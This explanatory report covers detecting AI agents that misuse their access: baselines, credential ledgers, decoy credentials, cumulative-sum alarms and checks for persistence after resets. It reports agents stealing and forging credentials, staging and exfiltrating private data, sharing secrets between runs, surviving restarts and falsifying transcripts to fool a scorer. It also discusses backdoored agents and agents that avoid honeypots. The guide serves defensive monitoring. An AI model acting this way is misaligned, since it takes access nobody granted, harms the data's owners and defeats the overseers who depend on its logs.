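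The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarizes the comments and invites further feedback on a rolling basis.

Despite its title, RAND's *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains* does not specify which events to record. It takes its definition of agent monitoring from a software vendor and lists four challenges, including linking an agent's output to business targets and judging how well people and AI work together. It then refers readers to NIST documents and more than a dozen commercial products. Its warning about model drift, a gradual change in how a model performs, is relevant to baselines, but a team designing a log for insider threats will get more from the survey by Wang and colleagues.

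### How behaviour analytics works

Once a team has logs, it can compare each run with what is normal. The established method is user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA), which looks for departures from a baseline because security teams have few confirmed attacks to build a detector from. An entity can be a laptop, a server or a software account, so the method extends to agents fairly easily. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) reports that surveys of the field repeatedly mention the shortage of confirmed attacks.

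The software first attaches each event to an entity, which is much harder when credentials are shared. It then turns raw log lines into features, which are numbers that describe behaviour, such as files opened per run, different credentials used, or writes to shared services. It works out the usual range of each feature from a period of past activity and scores new activity against that range. It combines the scores because one unusual value is weak evidence, then ranks the results so that an analyst can investigate those at the top. The team uses the analyst's verdicts to adjust the features and thresholds.

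Sharad argues in *The Insider Threat That Doesn’t Sleep* that agents require better visibility into what they do, not a new discipline. Sharad writes for Splunk, which sells behaviour analytics and so benefits from this conclusion, but the point about visibility is consistent with the gaps that Wang and colleagues found. Sharad also notes that choosing a baseline is difficult, because judging agents by human standards will set off many false alarms, while treating them as ordinary automation may miss real anomalies.

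### The standard score, peers and scope

The simplest way to measure how unusual a number is uses the standard score:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the observed value, μ is the mean of past values, and σ is their standard deviation, which measures how far values typically lie from the mean. Suppose that in its last 200 runs the billing agent opened 20 files on average, with a standard deviation of 5. In a run today it opened 38. The score is (38 − 20) / 5 = 3.6. If the counts followed a bell curve, about one run in 6,000 would score this high.

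Real counts often don't follow that curve. Most runs may open a few files and a handful may open hundreds, so high scores occur more often than the curve predicts. Maloof and Stephens used a different curve for the number of documents that staff opened in 15 minutes. A team could also use the percentile, the share of past values below the new one, which a single extreme value hardly affects. The standard score also fails when past values never vary. If an agent has never created an administrator account, the standard deviation is zero and the formula would divide by zero, so a team needs a simple rule for events that should never happen.

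A second comparison is with peers. Suppose other agents working on the billing program today opened 36 files on average, with a standard deviation of 6. The same run then scores only (38 − 36) / 6 = 0.33 against them. Perhaps the developers split the program into smaller files overnight, so every agent now has to open more. Comparing a run with its peers can point to an innocent explanation like this, but not reliably when the agents are all copies of one model.

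The task's stated scope is a standard that doesn't depend on past behaviour. If all 38 files belong to the billing program, the run stayed within that scope. In another run, the agent might open 21 files, one of which holds the payroll passwords. The standard score would be 0.2, which no detector would flag, but that one file matters more than the 18 extra files in the first run.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) gives another reason to check permission as well as behaviour. Its test included an AI agent and an ordinary program that ran the same script in the same shell, with the same pattern of network connections. They differed only in the remote service they contacted, so a rule based on behaviour alone had to flag both or neither. It concludes that the useful question is whether the organisation has authorised the tool.

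People state tasks vaguely, which makes it harder to compare a run with its scope. "Fix the billing fault" does not list the files an agent may open, and the cause of the fault might lie in another system. The access the launcher granted is a more exact standard, but only if the launcher chose it for this task rather than for everything the agent might ever do.

### Evidence from human insiders

Two American projects tested these ideas on real office networks. Maloof and Stephens built a system called ELICIT to find employees who read material they have permission to open but do not need for their work. They cite Leandro Aragoncillo, an intelligence analyst whom the FBI accused of printing or downloading 101 classified documents about the Philippines, a subject outside his assignments.

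ELICIT drew on 284 days of traffic from more than 3,900 users. Its 76 detectors covered different kinds of odd behaviour. One flagged people who printed from their office to a printer on another floor. Another compared the number of documents a person opened in 15 minutes with that person's own history, and a third counted documents taken from people outside the user's circle of colleagues. A Bayesian network, which combines pieces of evidence according to their probabilities, turned their alerts into one threat score per user.

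A red team, acting as attackers, then used their own accounts to steal information in ways modelled on real cases. The researchers did not know what they would take. ELICIT flagged them on 16 of the 19 days they were active. It also flagged an average of 23 other users a day out of 1,548, or 1.5 per cent. Among high-scoring users, the threat score had almost no correlation with the number of events, so the system was not simply flagging busy people.

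ELICIT missed one scenario because the thief took software from a store that no detector covered. Maloof and Stephens left two other attempts out of the results after finding that a wrong network setting had sent the traffic around their sensors. In an operational system, these would also have been misses. Administrative staff made up 10 per cent of users but caused 39 per cent of the false alarms, apparently because they worked across many departments. Agents with broad roles will probably cause many false alarms too. The test was also small, with only three people carrying out the six attempts that counted.

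PRODIGAL, a later project funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, had much richer data. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) describes the project. Software on the computers of about 5,500 people at an unnamed company recorded some 5.5 million actions a day, and the team computed over 100 features from these records. A red team led by CERT, the Carnegie Mellon programme, added invented malicious activity to the records of real users. The additions were rare, as real malicious activity is, and affected about 0.2 per cent of users.

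The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen malicious case above a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In October 2012, one of the best detectors reached 0.979. It used percentiles based on each person's own past days, which Senator and colleagues found to be the best comparison overall.

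A detector with a high AUC can still give an analyst few useful leads. The October data contained 44 malicious user-days (a user-day is one user's activity on one day). The detector ranked only two of them in its top 50, though 37 were in its top 5,000. In September, a detector designed for one plot, in which a leader recruits colleagues to steal company secrets, had a much lower AUC of 0.806 but put nine malicious user-days in its top 50. It did so well at the top of the list because it looked for a particular crime, and it ignored many of the days that did not fit. An organisation worried about hoarded credentials should probably build a detector specifically for them and run it alongside a general one.

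Comparing people with their peers also worked better than its AUC suggests. In September, the same algorithm had an AUC of 0.970 when it compared people with their own past and 0.863 when it compared them with everyone else on the same day. But the peer comparison put 20 malicious user-days in the top 500, while the comparison with their own past put three there. Results across the other methods varied widely, and some did worse than guessing.

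The team found that weak signals mattered in combination. When it removed 29 features that looked uninformative on their own, the AUC of its best September detector fell from 0.970 to 0.793. In *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios*, Young, Memory and colleagues later ran a combination of detectors on eight months of data and found a large variety of scenarios that the developers had never seen. *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* extended this to 16 months. The combination came within 5 per cent of the best single detectors, which the researchers could identify only afterwards. A team that cannot know in advance which detector will work therefore has good reason to use several.

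Few researchers have access to records like these, because companies rarely release them. Many use a synthetic dataset from CERT instead. Software generated the logins, emails and file copies of an invented company's staff, and CERT added malicious insiders. One popular version has 70 of them among 1,000 employees, or 7 per cent, about 35 times the share in the PRODIGAL tests. Maloof and Stephens had already warned that it is hard to engineer data with the right proportion of malicious activity and realistic ordinary activity. Simulated employees may behave more regularly than real ones, which would make unusual behaviour easier to spot. High scores on the CERT data are therefore weak evidence of how a detector would perform in a real office, and weaker evidence of how it would perform on agents, which the data does not include.

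### Tests on agent logs

Several groups have tried anomaly detection on agents since 2025, mostly to find failed work. In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) labelled more than 5,000 runs by groups of agents and looked for faults such as repeating steps in a loop or leaving out details. Their detectors were up to 98 per cent accurate.

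Results were much worse on a harder test, *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026), in which agents solved puzzles arranged like an escape room. The researchers knew the right answer at every step, so they could label mistakes automatically. They tried 25 detectors on 17,180 actions, about a fifth of which were wrong. The best detector without training examples had an AUC of about 0.60, the best trained only on correct actions reached 0.70, and the best trained on fully labelled examples reached 0.88.

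The 0.70 is probably the most relevant of these numbers, since a security team usually has plenty of ordinary runs and few or no labelled thefts. But the test may understate how well a baseline would catch hoarding, because opening a password file leaves a definite entry in the log, while a mistake in reasoning can look like any other text. None of these tests measured whether agents accumulated credentials or whether files survived a reset, so nobody yet knows how large that advantage is.

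Using another AI model as the detector has not solved the problem. *TrajAD* (2026) found that general-purpose models struggled to tell faulty runs from normal ones, although a purpose-built detector did better. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, detectors based on language models cost about a hundred times as much to run as conventional ones, and their performance varied greatly depending on the model behind the agents.

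Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, came closer to studying misuse. The test used 1,198 runs by agents based on six models. In half of the runs, the agent had a simulated backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by certain words or files, that made it gather and leak data. A detector trained on one model's runs was right 92.7 per cent of the time on that model but only 49.2 per cent on the others, no better than guessing. One reason was that pauses and durations that were normal for one model were unusual for another.

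Accuracy rose to 90.6 per cent when Sanna trained the detector on all six models and gave it the identity of the model behind each run. This is an easy fix, and a good reason to log the model and its version with every run. The result may still overstate the detector's accuracy, because the test included no backdoored run that blended in completely. Sanna checked that each one departed from the normal average on at least two features. The models also ran on different companies' hardware, which may explain some of the differences in timing.

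A detector can stop an agent only if it works during the run. Wang and colleagues compare nine anomaly-detection studies, four of which describe methods that work this way. The methods in the other five need the finished log, so they can find a script left on a server but can't prevent the theft of a password.

### Why agents are both easier and harder to baseline

An agent with a narrow role should be easier to baseline than an employee. If a company uses one to sort invoices, it may complete thousands of nearly identical runs in a month, without the variation that holidays and changes of mood cause in an employee's work. The company can also create a baseline by running the agent 200 times on copies of real tasks before giving it access to a live system. This works as long as the agent behaves the same way in the trial as it will at work.

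In PRODIGAL, comparing people with their own past worked best, but an agent run that lasts ten minutes has no past days to compare it with. The nearest equivalent for agents is a group of earlier runs with the same model, tools and type of task. These groups can become very small. A company with five model versions and 40 types of task has 200 groups, so 2,000 runs a week would average only ten per group.

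Every model change disturbs the baseline. Sanna advises retraining a detector every quarter and immediately after a major update, and collecting at least 100 runs from a new model before deploying it. Without those runs, a team cannot tell whether an agent is opening more files because it is hoarding data or because the new model is more thorough.

New tasks cause a similar gap, since everything about a first run looks unusual. Borrowing a baseline from elsewhere is unlikely to help. Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026), in *Rising From the Ashes*, list insider-threat detection among the security problems where a solution for one case does not carry over to another. They suggest that AI agents could eventually tailor solutions for defenders. Until then, a team with a new task has to rely mainly on the task's scope and on fixed rules.

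### Learning misbehaviour as normal

A baseline describes what agents usually do, which may not be what they should do. Senator and colleagues treated everything the company's real users did as legitimate, because malicious insiders were rare there. That assumption is fair for 5,500 office workers who act independently, but riskier for agents that are copies of one model. With a baseline built from OpenAI's June runs, for example, the agents' notes to one another might have counted as ordinary use of the package service.

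Even one bad run can distort the baseline. The billing agent's 200 past runs had a mean of 20 files and a standard deviation of 5. If one of them had instead been an unnoticed theft in which the agent opened 400 files, the mean would rise only to about 22, but the standard deviation would jump to about 27. Today's run of 38 files would then score 0.6 instead of 3.6. One theft would barely change the run's percentile, since 38 would still rank near the top, but percentiles would also fail if a tenth of the past runs had been thefts.

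*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a detector that compares each step with a baseline built only from successful runs. This isn't enough for security, because an agent that reached its goal with a stolen password would count as a success. People need to review at least a sample of the runs for misuse before the team accepts them as normal.

The team should also keep dated copies of old baselines. If the software updates the baseline every night, an agent that gathers slightly more each week may never look unusual, but a comparison with the baseline from three months earlier could reveal the growth. Checking the agent against its task's scope avoids this problem because the scope doesn't depend on past runs. A billing agent that opens the payroll passwords is outside its task even if 50 other billing agents have already opened them.

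## Spotting unusual accumulation of credentials and data

The billing agent that opened the payroll passwords opened a normal number of files, but security teams would have caught it at once by checking a list of the credentials it had been given. An organisation can keep such a list because it hands out credentials one by one, but it can't list in advance every file a task may need. Security teams can therefore check credentials almost exactly but have to rely more on estimates for data.

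### The credential ledger

A credential ledger is a table, built from the logs, that compares the credentials a run received with those it went on to read, test, use or create. Suppose the billing agent tries one of the payroll passwords, logs in with it to read salary records, and then creates a new key for the company's cloud storage:

| Credential | Issued | Read | Tested | Used | Created |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
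| Billing database password | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Payroll password | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cloud storage key | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The excess is everything the agent handled that the launcher did not issue:

excess = (read ∪ tested ∪ used ∪ created) − issued

Here the excess contains the payroll password and the cloud storage key. Each is a warning sign, although the task may explain it. The ledger needs no baseline, so it works even on the first run of a new task.

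Entries about the creation and use of credentials should come from the services that accept them, because an agent may be able to falsify its own transcript. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. About 7 per cent of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained such substitutions, all on a small scale. The agents did this to fool the test's scorer, and OpenAI found no case of them changing the logs that its monitors read.

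The team also has to compare the lists in the other direction, starting with the credentials each service accepted. On July 13, OpenAI's agents stole the key that Artifactory used to sign its access tokens, forged an administrator token with it, and logged in. Software that scans for known secrets would not recognise a newly forged token. But if Artifactory accepts an administrator token with no record of being issued, either someone forged it or someone forgot to record it, and the team should know about both. A stolen signing key should be treated as more serious than a stolen password, because whoever has it can keep making new credentials.

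### From finding a secret to sharing it

How much an excess credential matters depends on what the agent does with it. In the mildest case, the agent comes across a secret, perhaps in a settings file it opened for another reason, and may have no interest in it. A deliberate search is more suspicious. Elastic, a security monitoring vendor, offers rules that detect a search for several kinds of secret at once, or rapid reads of many stored secrets.

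Testing a credential is more serious. The agent logs in with it, or asks a service who owns the key, to find out whether it works. A test may take one request and copy no data, so a monitor that looks for large transfers will miss it. But an agent rarely does this by accident, because it has to pick out the secret and try it. Before posting the 14 Hugging Face credentials, the agent that found them confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform. Over the next two days, agents also tested at least two kinds of token for Hugging Face's internal messaging system.

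When an agent uses the credential, it acts with authority that nobody gave it, such as the authority to read salaries. That use normally stops when the run ends, but if the agent stores the credential, a later run can pick it up. OpenAI's agents kept credentials in the account they had taken over at Organization 1, and responders found some of those credentials there a week after the break-in.

Sharing is the most serious step because it gives many agents what one of them found. After agents posted a Hugging Face production credential on the message board, an agent in a separate run used it to obtain cloud storage credentials. Another agent used a posted credential to read ten protected rows of a dataset. The ledger for a run like that might contain only one unexplained credential, so a team should also keep a ledger for each shared location that records which credentials have appeared there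 and which runs have read them.

This ranking measures only how far an agent has gone. The danger also depends on what each credential opens, so the ledger should record that too. For example, an agent that tests an administrator's password deserves a faster response than one that shares the password to an empty test database.

### How many secrets are within reach

Coming across a secret is weak evidence, largely because secrets are so common. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted about 28.6 million new secrets in public code on GitHub during 2025, 34 per cent more than the year before. GitGuardian sells tools that find exposed secrets, so it benefits from alarm about them, but its counts come from scans of real code. Secrets are even more common in companies' internal code, where GitGuardian found at least one in 32.2 per cent of repositories, compared with 5.6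 per cent of public ones. A coding agent that reads a company's repositories will therefore come across secrets during its ordinary work.

The machine an agent runs on may hold more secrets. GitGuardian analysed computers compromised in an attack called Shai-Hulud 2 and found that 44 per cent held more than ten secrets and about 5 per cent held over 100. Most of the compromised computers were servers that build and test software automatically, which is also a common job for agents.

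People also write credentials into agents' own settings. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files. Of these, 2,117 (8.8 per cent) were valid, according to a GitGuardian blog post (2026). The company partly blames popular set-up guides that tell people to put keys straight into these files.

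An agent can receive credentials without opening any file. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,022 skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and code that equip an agent for a particular job, and found 520 that leaked credentials. The most common fault, which made up 73.5 per cent of the vulnerabilities recorded, was code that printed a credential as a debugging aid. This may do little harm when the output appears only on the programmer's own screen, but agent frameworks feed whatever a program prints into the model's context, the text that the model works from, so the agent receives the credential without asking for it.

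Coding agents may increase the number of leaked credentials. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026) reports that GitGuardian found leaked secrets in 3.2 per cent of public code changes co-written by Anthropic's Claude Code, compared with 1.5 per cent of all changes. The comparison doesn't show whether the agent or its user introduced the secrets.

Old secrets often still work. GitGuardian retested valid secrets it had first found in 2022, and 64 per cent were still active in January 2026. Deleting a secret from the original code may not help much. Chen and colleagues found credentials that developers had removed from 107 repositories but that survived in more than 50 independent copies.

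When an agent reads a secret it was not given, it makes sense to record the read in the ledger, but to alert someone only if the agent searches for secrets, tests one or uses one. Alerting someone to every such read would probably set off alarms all day.

### Decoy credentials

The idea behind decoy credentials, which have no legitimate use, is much older than AI agents. In the 1980s the astronomer Clifford Stoll planted fake files to track a German hacker. He included a postal address in them, which led the hacker to believe he could request more documents by mail.

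Augusto Paes de Barros introduced the term "honeytokens" on February 21, 2003, in an email to an intrusion-detection mailing list. Security teams already used honeypots, fake computers that exist only to attract intruders, and he suggested using fake accounts and documents in the same way. Spitzner (2003), in *HoneyTokens*, forwarded the email to a second list and added his own case for honeypots. He wrote that an organisation that receives 5,000 security alerts a day might get only five or ten from a honeypot, and that most of those would need action.

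A Symantec article (2003) from later that year recommended honeytokens mainly against insiders, who can reach places that outsiders can't. In its best-known example, a hospital adds a medical record for an invented patient called John F. Kennedy. No doctor is treating this patient, so an employee who opens the record is probably snooping. The article adds that someone who opens a decoy may simply be confused, and that the hospital would need other evidence to establish intent.

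Honeywords apply the same idea to passwords. *PHANTOM* (2026) credits them to the cryptographers Ari Juels and Ronald Rivest, who proposed storing fake passwords beside the real ones. A thief who steals and cracks the password database cannot tell which passwords are real, and trying to log in with a fake one alerts the server. *PHANTOM* uses details of an organisation to generate more convincing decoys, since an attacker may recognise a fake key if its naming style is wrong.

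Use of a decoy is stronger evidence of misuse than a statistical anomaly, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose again that a company has 10,000 harmless runs a day and its anomaly detector wrongly flags 100 of them. Agents misuse their access in ten more runs, and the detector catches eight. Only 8 of its 108 alarms, or 7 per cent, are real. Now suppose that agents use a decoy in five of the ten misuse runs and in one harmless run. Five of the six decoy alarms, or 83 per cent, are real. The decoy misses more misuse than the detector does, but a responder has much better reason to act on its alarms.

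The second figure depends on harmless agents leaving the decoys alone, and there is little evidence on whether they do. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, had a small AI model try to export records from a mock database whose debugging page leaked a working key. The agent succeeded in all 20 sessions. When Ghifiardi removed the leak, the agent failed in all 20. It also failed in all 20 when the page offered a decoy key, but in 19 of those sessions it used the decoy and the system cut it off. The decoy therefore prevented no more exports than removing the leak did, but it identified the client that had tried to get in.

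The position of a decoy seems to matter a lot. In an earlier trial with a different model, Ghifiardi left the real leak open and put decoys in a backup file and a disused part of the system. The agent found the real key, exported the records in six requests and never touched a decoy. This happened in only two sessions, too few to tell us much about how often agents ignore decoys, but a plausible explanation is that an agent with a working route doesn't need to explore. A company worried about its billing agent should therefore put a decoy among the payroll passwords, where an agent seeking access would look.

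Ghifiardi also recorded a false alarm. An agent playing a legitimate user had the correct key in its instructions, but it visited the debugging page, used the decoy key it found there instead, and lost its access. A human employee with a working password would have little reason to do this. Ghifiardi concludes that an AI model's use of a decoy is strong evidence but not proof, and favours responses that a team can easily reverse, such as the experiment's 15-minute block.

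All these models were very small by current standards. More capable agents may be less likely to confuse a decoy with their own key, but they may also be better at recognising decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that attacking agents can identify and avoid honeypots, and cites an experiment that let agents skip any machine they suspected was a honeypot. Untouched decoys are therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

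Using a decoy is a stronger warning sign than reading it. Within two months of naming honeytokens, Paes de Barros (2003), in *RES*, warned that any program that requests every row of a database table will also fetch the fake rows. Similarly, an agent that searches a whole folder for an error message may open a decoy file, but the search would not explain an attempt to log in with the password inside.

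Decoys can also reveal credential sharing between agent runs. Symantec's article suggests planting a different fake password in each executive's email, so that a login with one of them shows whose mail the intruder has read. A company could likewise plant a different decoy in each run's environment. If an agent then used a decoy from another run, the credential must have passed between the two. OpenAI is adding what it calls "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems, though it has not described how they will work.

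Defenders can also put decoys directly into the model's context. In *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026), the software that runs the agent's tools looks up the real credentials, and the model's context contains decoys as well. If a decoy appears in the agent's answer, the agent has leaked part of its context. The system also adds up estimated leakage over the whole conversation, in case an attacker extracts a secret bit by bit. The system does not cover credentials that an agent passes to a tool, which is a serious gap because agents often use credentials that way.

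### Volume, breadth, relevance and staging

An agent can accumulate data without any excess credentials by copying more than its task needs. The easiest thing to measure is volume, in files, records or bytes. In *AEBA*, Hunt, who works for the security vendor Securonix, gives the example of an agent that suddenly retrieves much more data than usual, but adds that the cause may be a legitimate change in how people use the agent.

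A limit on transfer size alone could easily have failed in July 2026. One private archive that OpenAI's agents took from Hugging Face was 16 megabytes. The larger CyberGym file was 731 megabytes, which is less than many software downloads. An agent that installs packages all day could legitimately transfer more than both. The ten protected rows that another agent read would add almost nothing to the volume transferred, and a file containing every password in a company might be smaller than a single image file.

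Breadth is the number of different places the data comes from, such as folders, systems or customers. If the billing agent opens 40 files in the billing folder, its volume is high but its breadth is low. Opening one file from each of 15 departments would be unusually broad, even though 15 files is an unremarkable volume. Most tasks draw on a few places, so high breadth can reveal an agent that is looking around. Breadth works badly as a warning sign for agents whose job is to search, such as one that answers staff questions from every document in the company.

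Relevance is harder to measure because it requires a judgement about the task. A reviewer, human or AI, can ask why the agent needed each group of files and whether anything in its final work depended on them. The reviewer also has to ask whether the data belongs to the task as the organisation meant it, because data can be relevant to the agent's goal and still fall outside that task. The customer data that OpenAI's agents reached at Hugging Face seems to have been relevant to their tests, but it was somebody else's private data.

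Staging means copying data to a holding place before removing it. A human thief might collect files in one folder for a week, then copy it to a memory stick. OpenAI's agents downloaded the 16-megabyte archive, encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset on Hugging Face. The 731-megabyte file went first to the application they had taken over at Modal and reached OpenAI's own systems a few hours later.

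Compressing, encrypting and uploading files are each ordinary steps, and backup programs do all three routinely. The sequence is more informative, particularly when the data is outside the agent's task. GitGuardian argues that monitors should also judge credential misuse by the sequence of actions, because installing a package, querying a credential store and contacting an outside server can each look harmless. Elastic has a rule for agent software that encodes or splits data just before it connects to a network.

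The best time to catch the data is usually before the upload, while it is still in the holding place and the team can still read it. Encryption hides the contents from any scanner further along the route. Splitting also gets data past a size limit, as each part of the 16-megabyte archive would have been only about 3 megabytes.

### Adding up small excesses

An agent can also spread its copying over time. Suppose it averages 20 files a day outside its usual folders, with a standard deviation of 5, and the team sets an alarm for any day above 35 files, three standard deviations over the mean. If the agent then starts opening 30 files every day, it opens 70 extra files a week without ever setting off the alarm.

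The cumulative-sum method, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total of the excess:

S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + x − μ − k)

Here x is today's count and μ is the normal mean. The team subtracts the allowance, k, each day so that ordinary variation does not build up. The total never falls below zero, so an agent cannot use quiet days to offset a busy week later. The alarm goes off when the total passes a chosen limit.

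With an allowance of 2.5 files and a limit of 25, each day at 30 files adds 30 − 20 − 2.5 = 7.5 to the total:

| Day | Files opened | Above the daily limit of 35? | Running total | Above the limit of 25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | No | 7.5 | No |
| 2 | 30 | No | 15 | No |
| 3 | 30 | No | 22.5 | No |
| 4 | 30 | No | 30 | Yes |

Statisticians choose the allowance and the limit by the average run length, the expected number of observations before an alarm (unrelated to an agent's run). This should be long while everything is normal and short once the mean has shifted, as the statistical software company SAS explains. If the daily counts followed a bell curve and did not influence one another, the settings in the example would cause a false alarm about once every 900 days, and the daily limit of 35 would cause one about every 740 days. The running total therefore gains its sensitivity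 without extra false alarms.

In practice, an agent's count would vary from day to day. If it averaged 30 files a day, it would exceed 35 on about one day in six, so the daily limit would catch the agent after about six days, compared with four for the running total. The difference is much larger for slower hoarding. At an average of 25 files a day, the daily limit would take about 44 days and the running total about 10.

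A graph of the total also helps show when the change began. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, plots an example of the running total without an allowance. The total stays near zero for seven samples, then climbs noticeably from the eighth, when the mean increases. An investigator who sees the same shape in an agent's record can look for a new model, a new task or a suspicious email around the day the climb began.

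The method misses hoarding that stays within the allowance. An agent that opened exactly two extra files every day would never set off the alarm, though it would open 730 extra files in a year. The mean also has to come from a fixed baseline so that it does not rise with the hoarding.

Short runs can hide accumulation. If each run lasts ten minutes and the count of credentials and data collected starts again from zero, no total builds up. The team needs to tie the total to something that lasts across runs, such as the agent's role, the account it uses, or the shared folder where the copies end up.

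### Why access serves almost any goal

Accumulation is a useful warning sign largely because a team doesn't have to work out the agent's goal first. Extra access and credentials help with almost any goal. A dishonest agent trying to leak documents needs to open them, and one trying to avoid replacement might seek control of the server it runs on. An honest but overeager agent might look for a password because its own login has failed. An agent following a prompt injection needs whatever the attacker has asked for.

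AI safety researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that agents with different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. An agent that meets an obstacle and notices that a credential would remove it has reason to acquire the credential, even if it has no desire for power. A credential may also be worth keeping before the agent has a use for it, since it leaves more options open.

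The 2026 incident fits this argument. One group of agents used other people's credentials to look for a missing file in May, and another used them to study an automatic scorer in July. Nobody would have thought to write a detector for agents curious about a scorer, but a detector for agents using credentials not issued to them could have caught both groups without anyone knowing their reasons.

Many bad goals lead agents to accumulate credentials and data, but most accumulation may still be harmless, because harmless agents also benefit from access. Accumulation is informative only to the extent that misbehaving agents do more of it than well-behaved ones. A well-behaved agent may want the same password but ask a person for it, or report that it cannot finish the task, and the ledger should show that difference.

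An agent can also do some kinds of harm without extra access. The billing agent could alter invoices with the permissions it already has, and its ledger would show no excess. Finding no excess is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than finding one is of trouble.

### Innocent causes and how to tell them apart

Ordinary coding agents already trigger security rules meant to catch credential thieves. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) analysed a week of data from customers' Windows computers in June 2026. Rules against credential theft accounted for 56.2 per cent of the blocks on AI agents' actions, counted by machines affected. The most frequently triggered of these rules blocks programs that decrypt the passwords and other credentials saved in a browser. In one case, the popular skill pack GStack triggered it while helping Claude Code to operate a browser. Sophos considers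 this almost certainly harmless, but it kept the rule because thieves do the same thing.

Accumulation has a few common innocent causes, each of which leaves somewhat different evidence:

| Innocent cause | What the team sees | What supports the innocent explanation | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad search | Many files opened in a short time, some with secrets in them | The search terms fit the task, and the agent ignores the secrets | The agent searches for words such as "password" or "token" |
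| Caching, where a tool keeps a local copy to save time | Extra copies of data or of an issued credential | The tool always saves them in the same place and deletes them on schedule | The agent moves the copies somewhere that other runs can read |
| Secrets left in code or printed output | The agent reads credentials it did not receive | Every run that opens the same code reads them | The agent tests one |
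| Excess permissions | The agent opens systems unrelated to its task | The launcher gives every run the same wide access | The agent copies data it never uses |

Excess permissions are a particular problem because the ledger may not show them as excess. Chen and colleagues explain that a skill often inherits all the privileges of the program that runs it, with no separate approval for each credential. The launcher has then in effect issued everything the skill holds, so nothing counts as excess. The team can get around this by checking which permissions past runs of the same task used. If 200 billing runs never used the payroll system, the team should remove that access and, until then, treat any use of it as though the launcher had never issued it.

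The order of events often shows whether an agent came across a secret by chance or went looking for it. If a debugging message displays a password and the agent carries on with its task, the developer's carelessness is enough to explain the exposure. If the agent's login fails and it then searches the disk for other passwords and tries three of them, it was looking for access, though perhaps only to finish its work. Comparing other runs of the same task also helps, because a file that the agent opens in every run is probably part of the set-up, unless the same document with planted instructions misled it each time.

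An agent's response to being blocked is less conclusive evidence of a threat than a person's would be. Sophos describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex tried to download Python from its official site. Security software blocked the tool it was using, so the agent tried several variations and then switched to a second tool that intruders also favour. The download was legitimate, and the agent was only trying to complete it. The same behaviour would have been alarming if the agent had been trying to open a payroll database.

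It also helps to check whether the agent told anyone what it had read. If it wrote "this folder contains payroll passwords, which I did not use", the team can check that statement against the payroll system's login records. A false statement is far more serious than reading the passwords. If the agent didn't mention them, that proves little, since it may not have thought them worth mentioning.

Elastic advises teams to keep credential alerts on even for approved agents, and to quieten only routine noise such as repeated package installations. This is sensible because a secret is still at risk even when the agent got it innocently. If an agent picks up ten passwords from a careless debugging message, they are in its context, and an attacker could trick it by email into sending them out. The team should fix the code that printed the passwords and may have to revoke them, even if it lets the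 agent carry on.

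## Spotting persistence across resets

If a billing agent creates a cloud storage key and saves a script on a shared server, deleting the agent's virtual machine at the end of its run leaves both in place, so a later agent could still use them.

### What counts as a complete reset

A reset is complete if a new run can then read or use nothing that an earlier run made, except what the organisation declared in advance. As a formula:

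leftovers = (made or changed by earlier runs ∩ within reach of a new run) − declared

The reset is complete when there are no leftovers.

Changes to a system can be a sign of persistence, just as new files can. On July 19, OpenAI's agents set up load balancers (services that direct traffic to servers) that may have exposed part of an internal system to the internet. A later run could use an opening like that even if the agent left no file behind.

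Data from an earlier run counts as a leftover only if a new run can reach it, so a team can keep evidence where the agent can't read it. For example, if the company copies the agent's disk to a store that only investigators can open, the copy is not a leftover. But if the agent has internet access, a new run can reach anything an earlier run posted on a public website.

The declaration should say what data may survive a reset, as well as where it may be stored. If it says only that agents may keep notes in a certain folder, an agent could leave the payroll password there and the reset would still count as complete. A better declaration might allow short descriptions of faults in the billing program that expire after 30 days.

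Checks can prove a reset incomplete by finding a single leftover, but they can't rule out leftovers they missed. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in early July 2026 OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem with Artifactory, but that the agents' message board was back within a day of the restart.

### Where things survive

The US non-profit MITRE publishes ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques that intruders have used against computer systems, grouped by purpose. One purpose is persistence, which in ATT&CK means keeping access through restarts, changed passwords and other interruptions. This definition covers only intruders who want to stay. Persistence as a warning sign for agents is broader, because an agent may leave a file behind with no such aim. The catalogue is still a good guide to where a team should look.

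An agent's own memory is the most obvious place to look for persistence across resets. Many agents save notes in files that their software loads at the start of the next run. The nearest equivalent in ATT&CK is a program that an intruder sets to launch whenever a computer starts. But a memory file is ordinary text, so a virus scanner would probably find nothing wrong with it.

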